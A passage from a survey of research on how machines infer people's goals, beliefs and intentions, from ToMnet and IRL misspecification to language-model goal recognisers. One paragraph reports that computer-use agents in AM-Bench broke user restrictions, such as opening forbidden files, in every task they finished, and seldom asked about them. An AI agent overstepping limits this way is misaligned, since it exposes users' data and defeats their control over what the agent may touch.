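The agents were programs moving around small grids with walls and coloured objects. In one experiment each agent had its own favourite among four objects, and ToMnet received only one move from each of a few earlier grids. Its predictions improved with each extra move. When the researchers limited the embedding to two numbers and plotted it, agents with the same favourite appeared close together, although nobody had given ToMnet the favourites as labels. This illustrates the reply to the labels objection in a world where predicting an agent's next move requires information about its favourite.

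ToMnet's embeddings also revealed a distinction that its designers had missed. They had trained one group of agents to find their way with a limited view and no memory, and the embeddings of this group fell into two clusters. Agents in one cluster followed walls clockwise, and those in the other followed them anticlockwise. An expert writing a list of agent types would not have included this distinction. The researchers could see such patterns only after adding a penalty that forced the embedding to be compact, because they found the numbers hard to interpret without it.

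The most striking test concerned false beliefs. An agent saw its favourite object, left to complete an errand, and then came back for the object. Sometimes the objects swapped places in the meantime. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, the agent returned to the old location, and ToMnet predicted this even though its input showed the whole grid. The result was much the same when the training data contained no swaps. However, ToMnet's estimate of what an agent could see was rather imprecise, and it overestimated the effect of distant changes.

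Rabinowitz and colleagues had to add labels to get ToMnet to output an agent's beliefs. They trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and used those reports as labels to train ToMnet. They concede that this will probably not scale, because nobody has such access to the beliefs of real people. ToMnet also predicted best when new agents came from the population it had trained on, because it had learned what those agents tended to do, and people might behave differently.

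### Learning goals from examples

*LSTM-Based Goal Recognition in Latent Space* (Amado, Aires and colleagues, 2018) applied learning to the task that Ramírez and Geffner had solved with planners. The observer saw pictures of a puzzle, such as a sliding-tile puzzle or the Tower of Hanoi, at several points in its solution and had to work out the final arrangement the player wanted. One network compressed each picture into a code of 36 ones and zeros. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence item by item and carries information forward, then read these codes and produced a code for the goal, which a decoder turned into a picture. Nobody had to write down the rules of the puzzle or a list of candidate goals.

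When the goal had appeared in training and the network was given 30% of the steps, it identified the goal in every problem for five of the six puzzles, and in five problems out of six for the other. It always returned a single answer. Ramírez and Geffner's planning-based recogniser often included the true goal too, but on two of the puzzles, with 10% of the steps, it did so by returning all six candidates. This comparison puts the recogniser at a disadvantage, because it had to use puzzle rules that another program had extracted from the pictures. With rules written by people, it included the true goal every time in the sliding puzzle at 30% of the steps, and returned only 1.3 goals on average.

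Amado and colleagues then tested the network on 150 problems, across five puzzles, whose goals were missing from the training data. It got none right. A sliding puzzle with eight tiles has 362,880 arrangements, so covering them all with examples is impractical. The network had the same weakness as a plan library, whereas a planner that knows the rules can find a route to any arrangement. GRNet, a later neural recogniser from 2023, is fast and accurate, but as Gusmão and colleagues point out, it still needs training data from each domain.

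### Language models as goal recognisers

Language models have changed this, because their training covers so many subjects that they can attempt goal recognition in a domain without any examples from it. Gusmão and colleagues tested this "zero-shot" ability in their comparison with the landmark method. The planning domains ranged from Campus, with two candidate goals, to Dock-Worker Robots, with about seven goals and plans of around 50 actions. The prompt contained the domain theory, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions. Each model had to score every goal so that the scores added up to one, name the highest-scoring goal or goals, and then explain its answer.

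An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal, which favours models that give several goals. Precision corrects for this by dividing the point for a correct answer by the number of goals it lists, so an answer with the true goal and one other scores half a point.

| Recogniser | Precision with 10% of actions | With 50% | With 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 39% | 64% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28% | 54% | 94% |
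| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 32% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 6% | 24% |

The landmark method was ahead until the evidence was nearly complete, when GPT-OSS-20B overtook it. GPT-4o gained precision only because it named fewer goals as it received more actions. It included the true goal 44% of the time with a tenth of the actions and 45% with all of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that such a model relies on general knowledge of what is likely and doesn't add up the evidence, whereas GPT-OSS-20B and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.4 do use it. Qwen's main problem was that it often returned no answer.

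GPT-4o's only perfect record was on Campus, which the researchers take as a sign that general knowledge is enough when the choice is simple. But when given 10% of the actions, it named both goals in 14 of the 15 problems. Its precision was therefore 53%, close to the 50% expected from picking one of the two goals at random.

Some features of the test may have made the models look worse than they are. The prompt did not mention that actions could be missing from the sequence, and some models treated the sequence as impossible. The researchers also had the models give scores before reasons, so that a model's explanation would not sway its scores, but this kept GPT-4o from working through the problem first. GPT-OSS-20B generated roughly ten times as much text per problem as GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4 only slightly more than GPT-4o. The amount of work each model did per problem could therefore explain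 part of the difference in how they used evidence. OpenAI has also released stronger models since these tests.

### Reading intent from instructions

Learned models face the least competition from expert-built ones in interpreting requests in ordinary language, because nobody can list in advance everything a person might ask for. Work on these requests also provides some of the best support for the reply to the labels objection. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages in a pair ended with identical words, but an earlier sentence showed whether the person wanted recognition or criticism. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the two apart just before the model replied.

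The probe was right every time in all six models on wordings it had not seen before, while a classifier that saw only the words was right 48% of the time. The probe was also right 99% of the time on two models trained only to predict text, with no later training as assistants. When the message only implied what the person wanted, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% from the words alone. So text prediction can produce an internal feature that tracks a speaker's intent without labels for intent. However, Kwon's main test involved only two possible intentions, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

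A model could have the feature and still not act on it. Three of the six models often gave unsolicited feedback to people who only wanted recognition, respecting their wishes 57% to 65% of the time. When Kwon strengthened the internal signal for "wants recognition" in one of these models, the rate rose from 65% to 98%.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a block-building game. If a speaker asks for a stack of red blocks and then a second stack without giving its colour, the natural guess is red again. For one speaker, the natural guess was always right, and without any examples GPT-5.1 made it 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%. For a second speaker, it was often wrong. GPT-5.1 and Gemini reported less confidence in their answers to this speaker's incomplete instructions, but Claude's confidence hardly changed.

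In another version of the game, a model could spend 5 points to ask a question, and it gained 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for a wrong one. The sensible policy is to trust the reliable speaker and question the unreliable one. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built 73% of the structures correctly. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, whoever gave it, and Claude asked the unreliable speaker only slightly more questions. They built 86% and 89% correctly, but spent points on answers they could have guessed. People who asked questions did so in 37% of trials with the unreliable speaker and 28% with the reliable one, even though they got no answers. Some expert-built models of language keep literal meaning separate from what a listener infers, so a designer can stop the system from making a particular inference with a particular speaker, but a language model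 has no such part to adjust.

Guessing has more serious consequences when a model can act. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five coding agents on 69 families of system administration tasks and found that they acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks, then ran five models with four kinds of agent software. The agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions. When the goal was ambiguous, such as a request for a "suitable summary" of a file instead of a line count, they succeeded 25.0% of the time, and when no goal was stated, they succeeded 12.5% of the time.

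These figures understate what the agents could do in practice. Some stopped to ask what the user wanted, but nobody answered. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised success to about 32% with ambiguous goals and 37% with missing ones. Some of the missing information may also have been impossible for anyone to infer. The agents did worst with restrictions the user had not mentioned, such as files the agents were not supposed to open. They finished 77.5% of these tasks but broke a restriction in every one they finished. They seldom asked about restrictions, so answering their questions would have raised the success rate only from zero to about 3%.

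## What is lost when the expert's model is wrong or incomplete

There is also a practical case for learning, because experts make mistakes and leave things out. The damage depends on the kind of mistake. An expert may overlook a goal, omit a feature the person cares about, or misjudge how people make decisions and mistakes.

### A goal missing from the list

Suppose the walker from the earlier example is going to a postbox a few steps beyond the café. The expert listed only the café and the library, so after two steps to the left the model still assigns the café a probability of 0.98. If the list had included the postbox, with equal priors for all three places, the café and the postbox would each have a probability of about 0.495. This result is less certain but better, because the walker would be equally likely to take those two steps on the way to either place.

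With the shorter list, observing more steps makes the model more confident but no more accurate. Each step on the way to the café multiplies the odds of the café over the library by 7.4, so they reach about 485 million to one when the walker arrives after ten steps. The walker then continues past the café. After the first step beyond it, each further step has a probability of 0.12 under either goal, so the odds stop changing. The model remains almost certain that the walker wants the café, even as the walker moves further away from it.

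Those low probabilities suggest that neither listed goal is right. Under either goal, five such steps in a row have a probability of about 1 in 42,000, compared with 1 in 32 for someone wandering at random. But Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with one another, so this evidence goes unused unless someone adds the possibility that none of them is right. If the postbox were next door to the café, the steps would look like a walk to the café, and there would be no such evidence.

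Standard tests of goal recognition do not measure how well a recogniser performs when the person's goal is not among the candidates it considers. The formal definition used in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) requires the true goal to be among the candidates, and every problem in the benchmark meets this requirement.

### A feature missing from the reward

When a feature is missing from the model, a system can learn something false about the features it has. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this with a robot arm that carries a cup near a person. The robot's objective is a weighted sum of features, and it adjusts the weights when someone pushes the arm. Suppose someone pushes the arm away because it is too close to their body, and the push also lowers it. If the robot has no feature for distance from people,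 it will learn to carry cups closer to the table.

The researchers' remedy is to estimate β from each push instead of fixing it in advance. The program works out the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent, ‖ ‖² measures effort, and k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. If the push took 10 units of effort, β is 3.5 when the gentlest equivalent would have taken 9, and 0.39 when it would have taken only 1. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it down, so a mostly sideways push that lowers it slightly gives a low β. A low β suggests that the person was trying to change something the robot has no feature for, so the robot adjusts its weights little or not at all.

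To find out which values of β to expect, the researchers asked 12 people to correct one feature of the arm's movement, either its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β with and without that feature on the robot's list. The estimates were significantly higher with it, and close to zero without it. But even pushes meant to correct a missing feature noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would learn things nobody meant to teach it.

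In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. When the robot had the relevant feature, the cautious method did not differ significantly from one that learned from every push. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot stayed significantly closer to the desired movement. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they did not rate it as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because neither robot could learn the missing feature unless someone taught it, and the cautious one only avoided spoiling other parts of the movement. The study was small, and people at home might give less clear signals than participants who were told what to correct.

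*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same idea works for whole demonstrations. When a feature was missing, β was low for every possible set of weights, and more demonstrations did not raise it. The walker model, by contrast, grew more confident with every step because its fixed β prevented it from treating the behaviour as unexplained. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests that a robot with a low β could stop and ask for clarification when a misunderstanding would be serious, or ignore the input when it already knows the task and is only accommodating preferences.

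### A wrong account of how people decide

A model can include every goal and feature and still misread people if it is wrong about what they know or how they choose. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who keeps forgetting their passwords. A model with no account of forgetting might infer that this person wants to reset them again and again.

They also describe Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The effort is the same whenever she does it, and finishing later is very slightly worse, so a fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day. One model assumes that she is rational apart from random slips. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she writes it, the model attributes the whole sequence to randomness, and its estimate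 of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A second model allows that she may discount the future hyperbolically, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Checking how well a model predicts actions may not expose this kind of mistake. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on the hundredth. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a small error about how the task leads to the goal could bring it below 99%. Anyone who chose between the models by their scores would pick the wrong intent, and might discover the error only when a shortcut appeared and the person took it. Data that could distinguish between the two models are also scarce. Online services may record that a student reads course notes most days, but they are less likely to record the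 exam or the internship that follows.

People's behaviour also changes as they learn. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated learners on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, an observer that treated the learners' behaviour as fixed still assigned the true reward a probability barely above 4%. Modelling them as learners was usually enough for good inference, even when the model got the details of how they learned wrong.

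People who are still learning can even reveal more about their preferences than experienced people do. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner who gets an apple and presses the same button again reveals that they like apples.

### Mistaking an ordinary action for a lesson

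People behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who simply pursues a goal, from a pedagogic one, who chooses actions that make the goal clear to an observer. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it watches a person choose between two equally good routes, one over grass and one on pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it infers a two-thirds probability that grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is pedagogic,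 it becomes certain. The pedagogic assumption makes the robot overconfident if the person was just walking, and the literal assumption makes it learn less than it could have if the person was teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake leads to an outcome at least as bad as the second in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Writing U for that payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's guess, the proof is:

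U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The first step holds because a pedagogic person is defined as one who does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The second holds because a literal robot is defined as the best interpreter of a literal person.

They then tested both robots on recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. The participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for their own points. Others were teachers, who knew that a learner would see their path and that they would earn the learner's points as well as their own. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with the ordinary players than the literal robot did with the teachers.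 Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with the teachers, although that difference could be due to chance.

One reason is that only 70% of the people who were supposed to be teaching fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so the teachers must also have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways. A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the teachers' actions much better, but giving it to the pedagogic robot did not improve its guesses.

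One model can predict behaviour better than another but infer intent worse. Milli and Dragan prove this with an abstract example, adapted here to people walking. Suppose three people want the café and six want the library. Of the café-goers, two turn left and one waits. Of the library-goers, two wait and four turn right. Two models both wrongly treat the goals as equally common. The first uses the correct rate of waiting, a third of each group, so it gives a waiting person an equal chance of wanting either goal. The second uses the correct rate for café-goers but wrongly has two thirds of library-goers waiting. It predicts behaviour less well, but it gives a waiting person a two-thirds chance of wanting the library, which is correct, because its error about waiting cancels its error about how common the goals are. Correcting only one of these errors would make its inferences worse.

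### How much error a model can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) goes beyond these examples to work out which mistakes matter in general for the standard behaviour models, assuming unlimited data. Suppose people with reward function R behave according to a rule g, but the system assumes a different rule f. The system will infer a reward function R̂ that would produce the observed behaviour under f, so that f(R̂) = g(R). The assumed rule is robust to this error if R̂ is always equivalent to R.

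Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence between R and R̂. The weaker standard requires them to agree on which behaviour is best. The stronger one requires them to rank every possible behaviour in the same order, which matters to an assistant that has to choose between imperfect options.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the weaker standard | Errors tolerated under the stronger standard |
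|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | Fails even without an error |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy, which assumes people value both reward and randomness | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard even when people make mistakes in almost any pattern, as long as the best action is still the most common. This condition holds for a walker who occasionally steps the wrong way, but not for Alice, who chooses the worse option on eight days out of nine.

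None of the three models is robust to errors in the assumed effects of actions or in the discount rate, which sets how much less a person values a reward they must wait for. Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount rate surprising, because researchers often choose that rate somewhat arbitrarily. However, their analysis counts any error in the reward function as a failure, no matter how small.

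*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviour the same way. It then works out how far people can depart from the assumed model before the difference passes a given threshold, and concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

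These results concern what a model can guarantee, so they don't show that large errors are common. The guarantee also depends on which reward functions are possible. For example, if a person cares about only one particular move, the discount rate doesn't affect which behaviour is best, so an error in it may do no harm. Limiting the model to a short list of simple goals caused the problem in the postbox example, but it can also rule out some of the worst mistakes.

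### Mistakes about what actions do

If a model treats a closed bridge as open, it may infer that the walker avoided it out of dislike. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier work reporting that mistakes about people's options can be catastrophic for inference.

Pereira tested goal recognition with two kinds of faulty domain theory, the first of which was incomplete. In 15 planning domains, he marked 20% to 80% of the actions' requirements and effects as merely possible and added some false possibilities. The original landmark method ignored everything marked as merely possible. Pereira's new version also counted facts that might be necessary for a goal, and looked for more landmarks as the observed actions came in. He scored both methods with F1, which rises when a method includes the true goal and falls when it names wrong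 ones.

| Share of the theory marked uncertain | Original method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.65 |

An expert who knows which parts of a theory are doubtful can therefore avoid much of the loss by marking them. But the test did not cover mistakes the expert was unaware of, because all the unmarked parts were correct.

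In the second kind of theory, a neural network learned the effects of actions from recorded movements. Its predictions were very accurate, with a mean squared error below 0.0002 in all five navigation problems, but replacing the true equations with the network still reduced correct recognition. In the three problems with 100-step plans, recognition fell from 77% to 46% when the program saw 5% of the path, one observation at a time. In the other two, which had 20-step plans, it fell from 73% to 65% when the program saw half of the path. Pereira suggests that small errors build up over a long plan.

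### Finding and repairing the errors

Defenders of written models admit that experts make mistakes but argue that people can find and fix them. An expert can add the postbox to the list without changing anything else. The better model of Alice differs from the other only in allowing for hyperbolic discounting. Sometimes a system can even work around a mistake by the person giving feedback. In an example from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), someone evaluating pieces of code misses a security flaw in one of them. A system that correctly models what the person believed about the code can still work out the right objective from their feedback.

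This reply works best when someone already suspects what is wrong. A walker who passes the café may want a postbox, be mistaken about where the café is, or be lost, and each explanation requires a different change to the model. A low β shows that the model does not fit the person, but not which part to change.

Defenders of expert-built models also point out that learned models can be misspecified. Bobu and colleagues stress that every model will fail to capture the motives behind some actions, whether or not experts designed its features. Amado and colleagues' network, for example, could not recognise goals that were missing from its training data, and nobody could fix this by simply adding the goals to a list.

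Gaps in a more flexible model can also be harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues warn that the richer a robot's set of hypotheses is, the more likely one of them is to explain a person's input fairly well even when the true motive is missing. The robot will then mistake the gap for slight clumsiness by the person, and it may need much more input, of different kinds, to detect that no single hypothesis explains all of it. Bobu proposes giving a robot several sets of hypotheses, some richer than others, and letting it switch between them when β is very low for every hypothesis in the current set.

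## The case for combining written structure with learned parts

A robot arm that estimates β can detect that its list of features is incomplete, but not which features are missing. The third position is that data can fill such gaps while experts still decide the model's overall form. Experts specify that people act on what they want and believe, and the model learns the content from data, such as what a particular person cares about or how people phrase their requests.

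The argument is that some facts about people are stable and others vary. Nearly everyone goes where they expect to find what they want, so an expert has to write that only once. What people want and how they ask for it vary too much for anyone to list, so a network has to learn them from examples. The written part also makes this learning easier, because far fewer explanations fit a handful of examples when the network only has to complete a mostly written model than when it has to learn the whole model.

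Researchers disagree about which part to learn from data. Shah and colleagues learned the planning procedure, but most combined systems keep a written one and learn a different part.

### Teaching a robot a feature

Suppose a robot carries a mug over someone's laptop and the person pushes the arm aside. If the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, it could ask for demonstrations and use deep IRL, in which a neural network like that of Wulfmeier and colleagues learns the reward from raw measurements. But a demonstration in which the mug goes around the laptop could also mean that the person likes curved paths, or cares only about keeping the mug upright.

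*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) proposed a different kind of lesson, called a feature trace. The person starts with the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strong, and guides it away to a distance that feels comfortable, where the feature is weak. They do this in several directions and from several heights. Because each trace concerns one feature, the robot does not have to work out what matters and how much it matters at the same time.

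A neural network φ then learns to give each position of the arm a number for the feature. For two positions on a trace, s and a later one s′, the numbers imply a probability that s has more of the feature:

P(s has more than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training raises this probability for every such pair, which makes φ decrease along the trace. It also pushes the probability towards one half between any two starting points or any two end points, so that all the traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The person does not normally have to assign numerical values, and a few traces are enough to produce thousands of comparisons. A trace of 31 positions contains 465 pairs, so ten of them give 4,650 comparisons, plus 90 between starting points and between end points. The robot then adds the feature to its list and uses the push it could not explain to learn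 how much weight the feature should have.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) compared feature traces with deep IRL on a real robot arm. In each of three tasks, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third: distance from the laptop, the table or a person. The researchers gave the feature-trace method up to ten traces and deep IRL up to ten demonstrations, which they chose to be as informative as possible. The demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces, averaging 61 positions against 31. The researchers then measured the error in each learned reward at 10,000 arm positions, many far from the training data. Feature traces gave a smaller error with every amount of data, and the overall difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (F(1, 595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). The error fell steadily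 with more traces but showed no such trend with more demonstrations.

The results were more mixed when the robot started with no features. For rewards that depended on one, two or three features, it received up to ten traces per feature, plus one, two or three demonstrations respectively. Deep IRL received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations for the same rewards. It eventually learned the one-feature reward well, since that reward depended only on height above the table, but it did worse on the other two.

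The researchers provided all of these traces themselves. They also asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. These features were much closer to the researchers' own than to an untrained network's. When the robot lacked only one feature, learning it from these novices still gave a better reward than deep IRL, even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations from the real arm. When novices taught every feature, the reward was not reliably better than deep IRL's. Errors in several features may add up, although using a mouse probably made them worse.

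The researchers told participants which feature to teach. People at home would have to identify it themselves, and for something as abstract as comfort, they might not know where to start a trace. Less obviously, the method also relied on expert judgement to choose the network's inputs. The researchers decided whether each feature needed the positions or the orientation of the arm, because the network learned coincidental correlations between the two and did badly when it received both.

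### Language models inside inverse planning

Physical guidance works for movements, but people also explain what they want in words, often incompletely. If someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, a helper has to infer from the plates how many to bring. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant called CLIPS that uses both a person's actions and their words as evidence of what they want.

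The written part of CLIPS describes how a cooperative person comes to make a request. The person has a goal, makes a plan for both themselves and the assistant, and starts on their own share of it. At any step they may mention a few of the important actions ahead. A planner and the Boltzmann formula determine which actions are likely under each goal. The language model estimates how probable the person's sentence would be as a way of describing those actions. Bayes' rule combines the two:

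P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

Suppose someone asks for "the red key" when there are two, one needed to reach gem A and the other to reach gem B. The words fit both plans equally well, so an assistant that used only the words would be left with odds of 1:1 and have to guess. If the person has just taken a step that is 7.4 times as probable under the plan for B as under the plan for A, the probability that they want B's key rises to 0.88, as in the walker example.

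Writing the structure by hand also let the researchers prevent a mistake. If an assistant that has not moved yet treats its own inactivity as part of the person's plan, it will infer that the person's goal requires no help. CLIPS counts only the person's actions as evidence about the goal, because the assistant chose its own actions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS in a two-player version of Doors, Keys and Gems and in a household simulator. CLIPS inferred goals more accurately and gave more useful help than a system that followed instructions literally, inverse planning from actions alone, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handled text and images. Its inferences were also close to those of human raters. However, GPT-4V is several generations old, so its result is weak evidence of what current models could do without the written structure. Experts still had to list the goals, which were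 four gems in the game and 6 to 12 tasks in the household.

AutoToM does not need such a list. In this system, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to propose the possible goals and beliefs and to estimate every probability in the calculation. One of these might be how likely a person is to open the fridge if they want milk and believe there is some inside. The program also decides which mental states to include. It starts with a simple model of the latest moment, then adds another mental state or an earlier moment if this improves a score:

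score = −(uncertainty about the answer) − α × (number of hidden variables)

AutoToM measures uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. The constant α sets the penalty for complexity, and the search stops once the score is high enough. The same program can therefore answer a question about what one person thinks another person wants without an expert writing a new model for it. When it came out, AutoToM had the best results on several theory-of-mind benchmarks.

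But the score rises with confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. If the language model failed to propose the postbox in the earlier example, AutoToM could become confident in a wrong answer and stop searching.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* reports a small test of a similar combination with real people. A person and a robot build a structure together from nine coloured pieces, and each has only the target view from their own side. The robot considers four views that the person might be trying to produce, and a language model rates how well the person's moves fit each one. This rating replaces the Boltzmann formula, which might require solving a separate planning problem for each view. Ordinary code rejects any physically impossible move, such as leaving a piece in mid-air.

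Five graduate students built with three versions of the robot. Before they started, their average trust score was 68.6.

| Robot | Average steps | Participants who finished | Average trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

Four of the participants gave up on the reinforcement learning robot in frustration, so its 10.2 steps are not a completion time. That robot had learned by practising with another learned player. In simulation, two such players finished all ten of their games, in five steps on average, but when one of them played with a language-model planner, that pair finished none. The learned player had apparently developed habits that work only with a partner trained the same way. This supports building some general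 assumptions about people into a robot. The evidence for goal inference is weaker, because a difference of 1.2 steps among five people could easily be due to chance.

### Behaviour as programs

Predicting routine behaviour may not require knowing people's beliefs and desires. At a pedestrian crossing, an observer only needs to know that people wait for the green light and then go, wherever they are heading. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called ROTE. It uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each program is.

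Every program predicts one action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, to allow for slips. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others has 0.02. One wrong prediction therefore makes a program 45 times less probable relative to a program that was right. ROTE also favours short programs, because a long one can fit the observations by describing them one at a time. To predict the next action, it runs the most probable programs and averages their predictions, weighted by each program's probability.

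Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts for characters in a grid world, such as patrolling the edges or collecting all the green blocks. Ten people then acted out the scripts without seeing the code. ROTE predicted their next actions better than a network trained to copy behaviour, a language model asked only to name the next action, and AutoToM. It did about as well as 25 human observers. The observers were better at predicting goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks into a corner, and ROTE was better at some repetitive patterns.

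The test suited ROTE because the participants were following scripts. The language models had at most 16 billion parameters, so AutoToM might do better with a stronger one. But ROTE also did best in a household simulator where language models, not scripts, controlled the characters. A program also has the practical advantage that it can run in a new place without new learning. When a character moved to a different map, ROTE's predictions became less accurate but were still better than the alternatives.

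The researchers also varied how much structure they imposed on the programs. The strictest version required a finite state machine, in which a character switches between a few fixed modes, such as "patrol" and "chase". For scripted characters, this version did as well as looser ones. For people, the best version specified the modes but left the rest of the code open. In the household simulator, where characters could not observe everything, the strict format did significantly worse than open-ended code. The right amount of structure seems to depend on how regular the behaviour is.

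ROTE lacks an explicit account of what the person wants, such as the smoker's wish to quit in Evans and colleagues' example. Jha and colleagues tested only predictions of actions, but they suggest that if a belief is just a tendency to act in certain ways, a program's internal states function as beliefs. This argument is less convincing for a wish that a person seldom acts on. The lack of an explicit account matters less when prediction is the only aim, as in related work where language models write cognitive models of people's choices in experiments.

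### Separate channels for beliefs and desires

Doering and colleagues took the opposite approach in the combined model from their pedestrian study, which keeps explicit estimates of beliefs and desires for all 24 destinations. One network uses ten of a pedestrian's earlier trips to estimate how much they like each destination. A second network uses those trips and five recent ones to estimate which destinations they believe are open. For example, someone who has stopped going to a café they often visited may think it has closed. A third network summarises the pedestrian's path so far on the current trip.

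The part of the model that predicts the destination receives only the 24 estimated desires, the 24 estimated beliefs and the summary of the current path. This is called a bottleneck because everything the model has learned from the earlier trips has to pass through those 48 numbers. A researcher can change one of them and see how this affects the prediction, without retraining the model.

The combined model's advantage over an ordinary network could have come from the labels in its training data. Doering and colleagues therefore trained a control with the same labels but no bottleneck, so it could use anything it had extracted from the earlier trips. They tested all the models on new pedestrians whose patterns of false belief were also absent from training.

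| Model | Correct with half the path | Correct with the full path |
|---|---|---|
| Written inverse planning | 40% | 94% |
| Network with the current path only | 28% | 44% |
| Network with earlier trips | 28% | 42% |
| Network with earlier trips and labels | 29% | 45% |
| Network with earlier trips, labels and bottleneck | 38% | 56% |

The bottleneck appears to account for most of the gain here, but the result is not stable. When Doering and colleagues retrained both models from five random starting points and tested them on familiar pedestrians, the control was right 25.3% of the time and the bottleneck model 19.6%. In a version of the simulator with more false beliefs, the two were about equal, at 30.2% and 30.5%. They conclude that the bottleneck's distinctive benefit is that people can edit it, not that it predicts better.

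Editing desires worked well. Halfway through a trip, the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated desires with those of someone who wanted something else, such as food instead of a class. The probability of the matching destinations rose by an average of 34 percentage points when they wrote the new desires by hand, and by about 15 when they used averages of the model's own estimates.

Editing beliefs had much less effect. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed reduced its predicted probability by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, nobody sets out for a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. Removing the belief channel changed prediction accuracy by less than a percentage point. The model had learned to predict destinations almost entirely from desires and the current path.

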